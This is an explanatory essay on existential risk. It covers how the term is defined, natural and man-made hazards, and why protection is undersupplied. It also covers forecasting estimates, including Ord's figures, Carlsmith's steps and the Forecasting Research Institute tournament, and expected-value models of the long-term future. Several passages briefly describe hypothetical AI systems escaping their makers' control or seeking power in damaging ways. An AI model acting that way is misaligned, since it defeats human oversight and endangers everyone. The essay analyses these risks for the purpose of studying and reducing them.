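# Safeguarding humanity against existential risk: how priorities are chosen and which institutions do the work

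## What is an existential risk, and why might too little be done about it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would pose one. So might a nuclear war, an engineered virus, or artificial intelligence that its makers could not control. A small field of philosophers, scientists and policy specialists studies these dangers, and some donors and governments pay for work to reduce them. They disagree about which danger is largest and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "existential risk".

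### Definitions

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call this perhaps the most canonical definition to date. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, describes existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorts the possible catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

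The United States Congress adopted a narrower definition when it wrote the term into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A separate term, global catastrophic risk, covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", whether or not humanity could recover. The same law requires a regular federal assessment of both. Four cases show where the definitions differ.

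| Case | Bostrom | Ord | U.S. Code, existential | U.S. Code, global catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: an asteroid ten kilometres wide kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrecoverable collapse: the survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent tyranny: one totalitarian state rules the world and nobody can ever remove it | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
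| Recoverable pandemic: a disease kills a tenth of humanity and the world rebuilds | No | No | No | Yes |

Ord and Bostrom both define existential risk by whether the loss would be permanent, not by how many people would die. A permanent tyranny might kill far fewer people than a pandemic and still qualify. Ord deliberately excludes even a terrible new dark age if humanity could recover from it. The two definitions are close but not identical. Bostrom's also includes a future where people live in reasonable comfort but stop developing long before they might have, and it is doubtful whether that counts as the "destruction" of potential that Ord has in mind.

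Someone living through a collapse could not tell whether civilisation would recover from it. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, no event in the last few thousand years has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so it is very hard to know how civilisation would respond to one that did. The report takes no position on whether recovery is likely. This uncertainty is a large part of why people who care mainly about extinction also work on disasters that would probably not cause it.

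### The hazards

Among natural hazards, asteroids, comets and very large volcanic eruptions would do much of their killing by throwing material high into the atmosphere, which would block sunlight, cool the planet and make harvests fail. A gamma-ray burst, a narrow beam of radiation from an exploding star or the merger of two very dense stars, would strip away ozone if it came from close enough. Natural pandemics have killed enormous numbers of people, but the Global Priorities Project doubts that one could cause human extinction. Researchers attributed only 31 of the 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals and amphibians among those 31 lived all over the globe, as humans do.

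The man-made list is longer and less settled.

- **Nuclear war.** The blast, fire and radiation would probably not wipe out even the warring countries, but smoke from burning cities could bring on a "nuclear winter". In one model that the Global Priorities Project cites, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops food growing for four or five years, with some survivors perhaps in Australia and New Zealand. How the climate would really respond is very uncertain.
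- **Extreme climate change.** The likeliest levels of warming are very unlikely to cause extinction. The worry is the small chance of much higher ones (some research suggests that 11–12°C would make most of the planet uninhabitable), together with the strain that warming puts on everything else. Reflecting sunlight back into space could cool the planet quickly, but if a thick reflecting layer were in place and the programme stopped suddenly, the warming would return very fast.
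- **Engineered pandemics.** A natural pathogen that kills too efficiently tends to run out of hosts before it can spread. A designer might get round that trade-off.
- **Artificial intelligence.** A system that outperformed humans at all relevant intellectual tasks could cause grave harm through goals or side effects that its makers did not intend. It could also help people to build other weapons.
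- **Global totalitarianism.** Past totalitarian states fell partly because freer and more successful rivals surrounded them. A world state would have no rivals, and modern surveillance would make its hold easier to keep.

The Global Priorities Project also includes risks that nobody has thought of yet. At the start of the twentieth century, few people could have foreseen nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

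Some hazards are state risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts. For example, as long as humanity lives on Earth and cannot deflect large asteroids, each further year adds to the chance that one hits. If the yearly probability is *p* and stays constant, the probability of at least one strike in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An illustrative risk of one in a thousand per year, which is far above the real risk for asteroids, comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a millennium.

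A transition risk is one that humanity runs once, while passing through a change. The usual example is the arrival of AI systems more capable than people. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, traces the distinction between state and transition risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and explains how it affects timing. (The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.) The danger from a state risk builds up the longer it lasts, so there is always some reason to end it sooner. A transition risk gives no such general reason to hurry or to delay, because a change that takes twenty years is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that takes ten, though delay helps if people use it to prepare.

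The EA Forum entry also argues that natural risks are mostly state risks, that man-made ones are mostly transition risks, and that most of the total danger therefore lies in transitions. This seems too quick, because nuclear arsenals are man-made but pose a state risk. Ord describes how, on 27 October 1962, an American warship used depth charges to try to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The captain, who was out of radio contact and thought war might have begun, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. His political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, that would have been enough, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. The danger that day came from the continued presence of nuclear torpedoes at sea rather than from a technological transition.

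### How the subject took shape

Nuclear physicists were among the first to organise around the danger. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock, whose hands are set closer to midnight when its editors think the world is closer to destroying itself. Beard and Torres trace this history through the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race, to the nuclear-winter studies of the early 1980s. Those studies drew on Luis and Walter Alvarez's 1980 proposal that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the sky with dust. In 1990 the identification of a vast crater in Mexico persuaded most scientists that such catastrophes do happen. During the 1990s astronomers set up systematic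 searches for asteroids that might hit the Earth, while concern about nuclear war declined. Ord observes that twentieth-century discussion of human extinction had been almost entirely about nuclear war, so it faded when the Cold War ended.

Philosophers then took it up in a more general form. John Leslie wrote about human extinction in the 1990s, and Bostrom's 2002 paper grouped all the routes to permanent ruin into one category. The astronomer Martin Rees reached a wide public with a book on the same theme in 2003, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. After 2009 the effective altruism movement brought in recruits and donors, along with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Beard and Torres, who criticize parts of this inheritance, argue that the field's first wave grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology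 will carry people beyond their biological limits. They say it traced each catastrophe to a single cause, a method that works only where the causal paths are few and simple. Researchers in a more recent wave study how whole global systems fail. One can worry about everything in the table above without sharing the transhumanists' hopes.

### Why safety may be undersupplied

One reason governments may do too little about existential risk, despite the high stakes, is that protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits from it, whether or not they helped to pay.

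Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population, roughly the share of the United States, could spend $1 billion on a measure worth $10 billion to the world, spread evenly over everyone alive. The country would pay the whole cost and receive 4% of the benefit, or $400 million. It would lose $600 million, so it declines, and the world forgoes a net gain of $9 billion. For the country to justify acting alone, the benefit to the world would have to be at least 25 times the cost. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point with a figure of 5%, and adds that each country does best if all the others pay while it does not.

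The evenly spread benefit is a simplification. A rich country has more wealth to lose and may reckon its share well above 4%. Some measures are also cheap enough to clear the bar, and a single powerful state could in principle divert an asteroid by itself. Preventing nuclear war needs most of the world's nuclear powers to agree, and no world government exists to make them. (Treaties can overcome the problem, as the agreement to protect the ozone layer did, but states join them voluntarily.)

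Even a world government would not fully solve the problem, because most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival have not been born. They cannot vote or pay, so an electorate of everyone now alive would still count only its own share of the benefit. The present generation saves the cost of precautions while later generations bear the risk, which the Global Priorities Project calls temporal free riding. Governments do sometimes take the distant future into account. Some have considered periods of up to a million years when planning nuclear waste storage, but that waste already exists and has to be stored somewhere.

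Lack of precedent is another reason too little may be done. Societies usually learn safety from accidents, as when a ship sinks and the rules on lifeboats change. Nobody can learn that way from extinction, and there are few tested rules to borrow for engineered viruses or superhuman AI. People also judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there is no example of human extinction. In a survey of Americans cited by 80,000 Hours, over 30% put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below one in ten million. The organisation considers that far too low, even counting only natural hazards.

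Finally, people respond weakly to scale. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups how much they would give to stop birds drowning in oil ponds that had no covers. The first group offered $80 to protect 2,000 birds, the second $78 for 20,000, and the third $88 for 200,000. People may likewise respond too little to the difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everyone. But these were hypothetical payments for wildlife, and defence ministries do not set their budgets by surveying the public. As an explanation of what governments do, this is probably the weakest part of the argument, and the public-good reasoning is the strongest, since it would hold even if every official were perfectly rational.

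### Expected value and the next dollar

All of this gives reasons to expect too little effort, but it cannot show that there is too little. That would require knowing what more effort would achieve, and estimates of this rely mainly on two ideas.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours supposes a 3% chance that everyone dies this century, with 10 billion people alive, and gets 300 million expected deaths. This figure puts a small chance of an enormous loss on the same scale as a likely, smaller one, but it is not a forecast of how many people will die. By this method, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as a programme certain to save 10,000 lives. Not everyone accepts that the two are equally good, and the first becomes far more valuable if one also counts the people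 who would otherwise never be born.

Marginal spending means the next dollar spent, rather than the total or the average. Asteroid tracking has been well worth its cost, but by 2017, on the Global Priorities Project's figures, astronomers had already found about 94% of nearby asteroids a kilometre or more across, so another dollar spent looking for asteroids of that size achieves much less than the early dollars did. The same reasoning makes empty fields attractive. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, a guide for donors last updated in 2019, compares them to large uncrowded markets, where an early investor can find easy gains. The advantage shrinks as others arrive, and 80,000 Hours wrote that it might turn to a different problem if the resources going into these risks grew a hundredfold. A field can also be empty because little can be done in it, as with protection against gamma-ray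 bursts, on which hardly anyone spends money.

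## How likely are the catastrophes, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The 3% chance of extinction in the expected-value example was only an assumption. Published estimates for roughly the next century range from about 1% to about 17%, partly because they are for different outcomes (extinction in one case, any existential catastrophe in another) and partly because forecasters disagree. Researchers can at least count past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, but no comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or AI, so every figure for those risks is somebody's judgement.

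### Natural hazards

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large natural disasters happen. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects the published figures. An asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about every 6 million. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that may have caused several mass extinctions, come about every 32 million years.

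Even these figures are uncertain. Two studies of eruptions that throw out 1,000 cubic kilometres of material put the average interval at 1.1 million years and at 17,000 years, a 65-fold difference. Turning a frequency into a probability of extinction also requires a judgement about what share of such eruptions would kill everyone. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives an estimate that a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to threaten civilisation in the next century. That ratio must depend heavily on which of the two eruption intervals one accepts.

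A list of hazards also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, including Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, avoid this problem by starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. They infer that the total risk from natural hazards, known and unknown, must be low enough to make surviving that long plausible.

If the yearly rate of extinction, μ, is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 87,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a 10% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which are equivalent to about 0.7% and 0.11% per century. If we count from the emergence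 of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same 10% test gives a yearly ceiling of 1 in 870,000.

The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000. The chance that the rate really is that high is a different quantity, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the record. The 1 in 87,000 figure is only an upper limit, and humanity's record so far could look exactly the same if the true rate were a hundred times lower.

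The usual objection to estimating extinction risk from how long humans have survived is that people can make the estimate only if humans haven't already died out. They will therefore find an unbroken record of survival however dangerous the world is.

One test of this uses a model in which early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and in which this step could come at any time. If extinction were very likely, the few who reached the step would mostly have reached it quickly. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the survivors would have reached it after about 1,000 years on average and would see only a short history behind them. Humans have a long history, so the record is still evidence against a high extinction rate. In this model the bias always less than doubles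 the ceilings, and it raises the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 by only about a fifth.

The reply fails if the step takes a fixed length of time. If no species could do science in under 200,000 years, every scientist would belong to a species that had survived at least that long, and could learn nothing about extinction risk from that survival. The paper describes this as implausible, because it requires near-certainty that an early start was impossible. It also notes that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is some evidence that the timing could have varied, although making ornaments is far simpler than doing science. The checks against other species seem more convincing, since they depend much less on human luck. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years,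 and the highest mammal extinction rate cited in the paper is about 1 in 550,000 per year, well below both ceilings derived from humanity's 200,000 years.

The bound covers only extinction. It does not apply to an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of those 200,000 years. It also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, which excludes nuclear weapons and everything invented since. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk in that year alone was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the higher ceiling. The paper treats this as a sign that man-made risks are larger than natural ones. They probably are, but this comparison is less certain than the bound itself, because the "one in a thousand"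 is a supposition and the odds of war are one president's impression.

### One person's estimates

In his book, Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000. His total is 1 in 6, and most of it comes from AI and engineered pandemics.

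Ord could base his estimates for natural hazards on how often they have occurred. For AI, he starts from a view common among researchers, that systems able to outperform people at almost every task have about an even chance of arriving this century. He then judges, with no dataset to draw on, how likely people would be to stay in control of them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an EA Forum post, quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". Taken literally, this means his 1 in 10 for AI could be anywhere from about 3% to about 30%, and the top of that range is well above his total for all risks combined.

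The post also raises the concern that readers will anchor on the figures, starting from Ord's number and never moving far enough away from it. The number has certainly spread. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article on the science news site Phys.org, mentions the headlines it drew and a speech in Melbourne by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh. People who repeat the number also tend to narrow its meaning, as in the article's title. Ord's 1 in 6 is for any existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

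Other estimates of the existential risk from AI are very different. Hadshar, who wrote up results for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that tests methods of prediction, lists several. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the risk at 5% by 2070. Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, put it at 0.0005% by 2120, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure.

Carlsmith at least shows how he reached his number, so a critic can say which step is wrong. He gives a 65% chance that building AI systems capable of strategic planning becomes feasible, 80% that the incentives to build them are strong, 40% that safe versions are much harder to make than versions that merely look attractive, and 65% that some of the deployed systems then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together they come to about 14%, and further steps bring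 the risk of existential catastrophe down to 5%. But the result depends heavily on the exact figures. If each of the four were twenty percentage points lower, which would not be unreasonable, the product would fall from 14% to 2.4%.

### The forecasting tournament

One response to this spread is to ask many people and pay them to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 80 experts on the various risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed another team's reasoning. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction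 as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

Waiting until 2100 to pay the winners is impractical, so for questions about dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they come. It also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Reciprocal scoring gives people a motive to take the question seriously, but it rewards knowledge of the crowd's opinion, so the person who best predicts that opinion wins even if the crowd is wrong.

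The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts, as Hadshar reports them, beside Ord's estimates. Ord's estimates cover a period about twenty years longer and include outcomes other than extinction.

| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
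| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the catastrophe most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but they put its chance of causing extinction more than fifty times lower. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

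Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the size of the risks, and they agree less than Hadshar claims on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural hazards. Both put AI first, but Ord thinks it is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think it is only about five times as dangerous. Ord also considers engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters consider them about a seventh as dangerous. (The superforecasters' pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders feared that open discussion of the subject might spread dangerous information.) The superforecasters' extinction figures for individual risks add up to less than half of their 1% total. They may have left room for unknown dangers, or the gap may arise only because medians do not add up neatly.

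According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

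### Why the two sides did not converge

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap between their forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was then 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Without that assumption, the medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. Much of the argument was about how an AI would kill everyone. Sceptics pointed to the logistics and to the millions of people who live in remote places, while the more worried participants answered that there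 were many possible routes and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, explain the deadlock psychologically. They argue that people who weighed the evidence impartially should have moved towards each other, but that people who look for confirmation of what they already think will not, especially when the question is so distant that they will never be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

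The tournament's format may also have contributed to the deadlock. A participant who commented on the institute's announcement recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Others disliked arguing through comment threads. A deadlock is weaker evidence of stubbornness when the participants are tired volunteers who haven't properly talked the question through.

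The same discussion raised doubts about the experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were therefore an unrepresentative sample of people who know about nuclear weapons or machine learning, and were probably more worried than their colleagues. The forecasters who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of every risk. But the superforecasters did better at it mainly by predicting one another, and as Hadshar points out, they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

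A more basic problem is that estimates of very small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked the public for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. A percentage scale seems to draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to this, which is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, their estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand. This is probably the best reason not to rely on the difference between, say, 0.01% and 0.074%.

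### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters badly. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three standard AI tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension), superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

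That does not show that the experts were right about the danger too. They also overestimated progress in green technology, and by more than the superforecasters did. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's. People who forecast the short-range questions well were about as worried about extinction as those who forecast them badly.

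The superforecasters' mistake about AI is some reason to doubt their estimate of the danger. If they underrated it only because they expected slow progress, correcting the mistake would raise their estimate to roughly 1%, the figure they gave for a world with AGI by 2070. That is more than four times their original figure but still far below the experts'. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

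### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the round that ended in June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert puts the risk at 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert puts the risk at 10%, and the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Panellists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

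These figures are conditional, and most of the panel does not seem to expect the faster world so soon. In the previous round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that happening, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That round's definition of AGI is demanding, but it covers only non-physical work.

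That round also repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings had risen by 0.39 and experts' by 0.20, which left the two groups close together. Nine months of events seem to have brought them closer on AI's importance, although debate had not brought them closer on its dangers. Readers need to check exactly what the panel was forecasting, since a rating of AI's importance doesn't measure its danger. After outside criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report that had blurred the difference between predicting what will happen and predicting what other panellists would say.

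### Doing without a single number

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the United States Congress required in 2022, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives likelihoods only "where feasible", together with the uncertainties and whether each risk is likely to change over the next decade. It does not give an overall probability of disaster. There is a good case for omitting one, because an asteroid frequency comes from craters and telescopes while an AI probability comes from a survey, and their sum would be only as reliable as the survey.

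Anyone dividing a budget between asteroids and AI still has to assume some ratio between the two risks. Impact frequencies are good enough for estimating the asteroid risk. The survival bound implies that all natural hazards together, including unknown ones, probably carry less than about a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, so a man-made risk of even 1% would outweigh them all. But we have only judgement to tell us whether any man-made risk is that high, and asking groups for estimates has so far done more to measure the disagreement than to settle it. The tournament's two medians for AI extinction were 0.38% and 3%, and work that cuts the risk by a given fraction is worth about eight times as much if the higher figure is right.

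## How much is it worth to make a catastrophe less likely?

The value of reducing a risk depends on what one counts as lost. One could count only the people killed, but many writers on existential risk also count everyone who would have lived afterwards. Including these future people makes reducing the risk worth far more, but how much more depends on how long humanity would last if it survived this century.

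### The size of the future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

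Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on this. If a billion people live at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) therefore saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. His larger calculation allows for minds that run on computers, which could bring the total to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own text gives the equivalent of 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low, but the slip works against him.)

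Nick Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this maxipok and treats it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. It differs from the better-known rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Because nobody can rule out extinction entirely, following that rule would mean always doing whatever is best if extinction is imminent.

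The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. It also treats 10¹⁶ as the number of lives at stake, but that is only the number that could exist, since humanity could survive this century and die out in a later one. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) allows for this by giving humanity only a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. With ten billion people in each century, that still leaves 10¹⁴ expected lives.

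Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use the same number as the lowest of three estimates. They argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today, at least when people choose how to spend money or which career to follow. Their benchmark is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows their estimates of how many lives $100 would save in expectation if spent on reducing the risk of extinction or an equally bad outcome from AI.

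| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, because even a very small chance that people settle the galaxy outweighs every smaller scenario. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets. The AI estimate also has the least data behind it. It assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Both numbers are Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement.

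The asteroid figures are better founded but still vary widely. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk, which comes to $400 per life if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. The asteroid row above comes to more than $3 million per life for the same number of future people. The projects differ, and the second calculation assumes that a 10 km asteroid would have only a 1% chance of causing extinction. Still, the two calculations share two authors, and their results differ by a factor of several thousand.

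### If the risk never falls

The future is only as valuable as humanity's chance of living to see it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to show how much this matters. Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the future is

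*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and later risks stay as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

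*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high the risk is. A higher risk gives people more to prevent this century, but it also leaves less of a future to protect, and the two effects exactly offset each other. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it gains only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher: 0.05*v* at a 20% risk and 0.5*v* at 2%, where *v* is the value of one century.

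If ten billion people live in a century, a tenth of a century is still as valuable as a billion lives. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk could be well worth doing, but he denies that a tiny reduction in risk must outweigh everything else. In this model, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

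Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century gains 0.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5*v*. At a risk of 0.2%, the gains are 50*v* and 49,950*v*, so faster growth raises the value of reducing risk mostly for people who think the danger is small. Lowering the risk permanently doesn't help much either, since cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century to come gains only five-ninths of a century's value.

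### Reasons to think it might

Many people who think existential risk is high believe in a time of perils, meaning that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. In the constant-risk model, surviving this century was worth 5*v*, so the extra two percentage points were worth 0.1*v*. If the risk falls as supposed, surviving is worth 1,000*v* (*v* for this century and 999*v* for the later ones), so the same two percentage points are worth 20*v*, which is 200 times as much.

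If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the safe future that follows, at the later risk, is worth *V*, Thorstad's formula for the gain is *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*. Nearly all of the gain comes from the second term, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. The table applies the formula to a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
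|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for this weekend and has a long life ahead if they survive, so they should do almost anything to improve their odds. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time left.

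Even 20*v* is far below what Bostrom had in mind. An expected future of a billion years requires a risk of about one in ten million per century. Natural hazards alone could exceed that, since mass extinctions seem to have occurred once every 30 to 100 million years.

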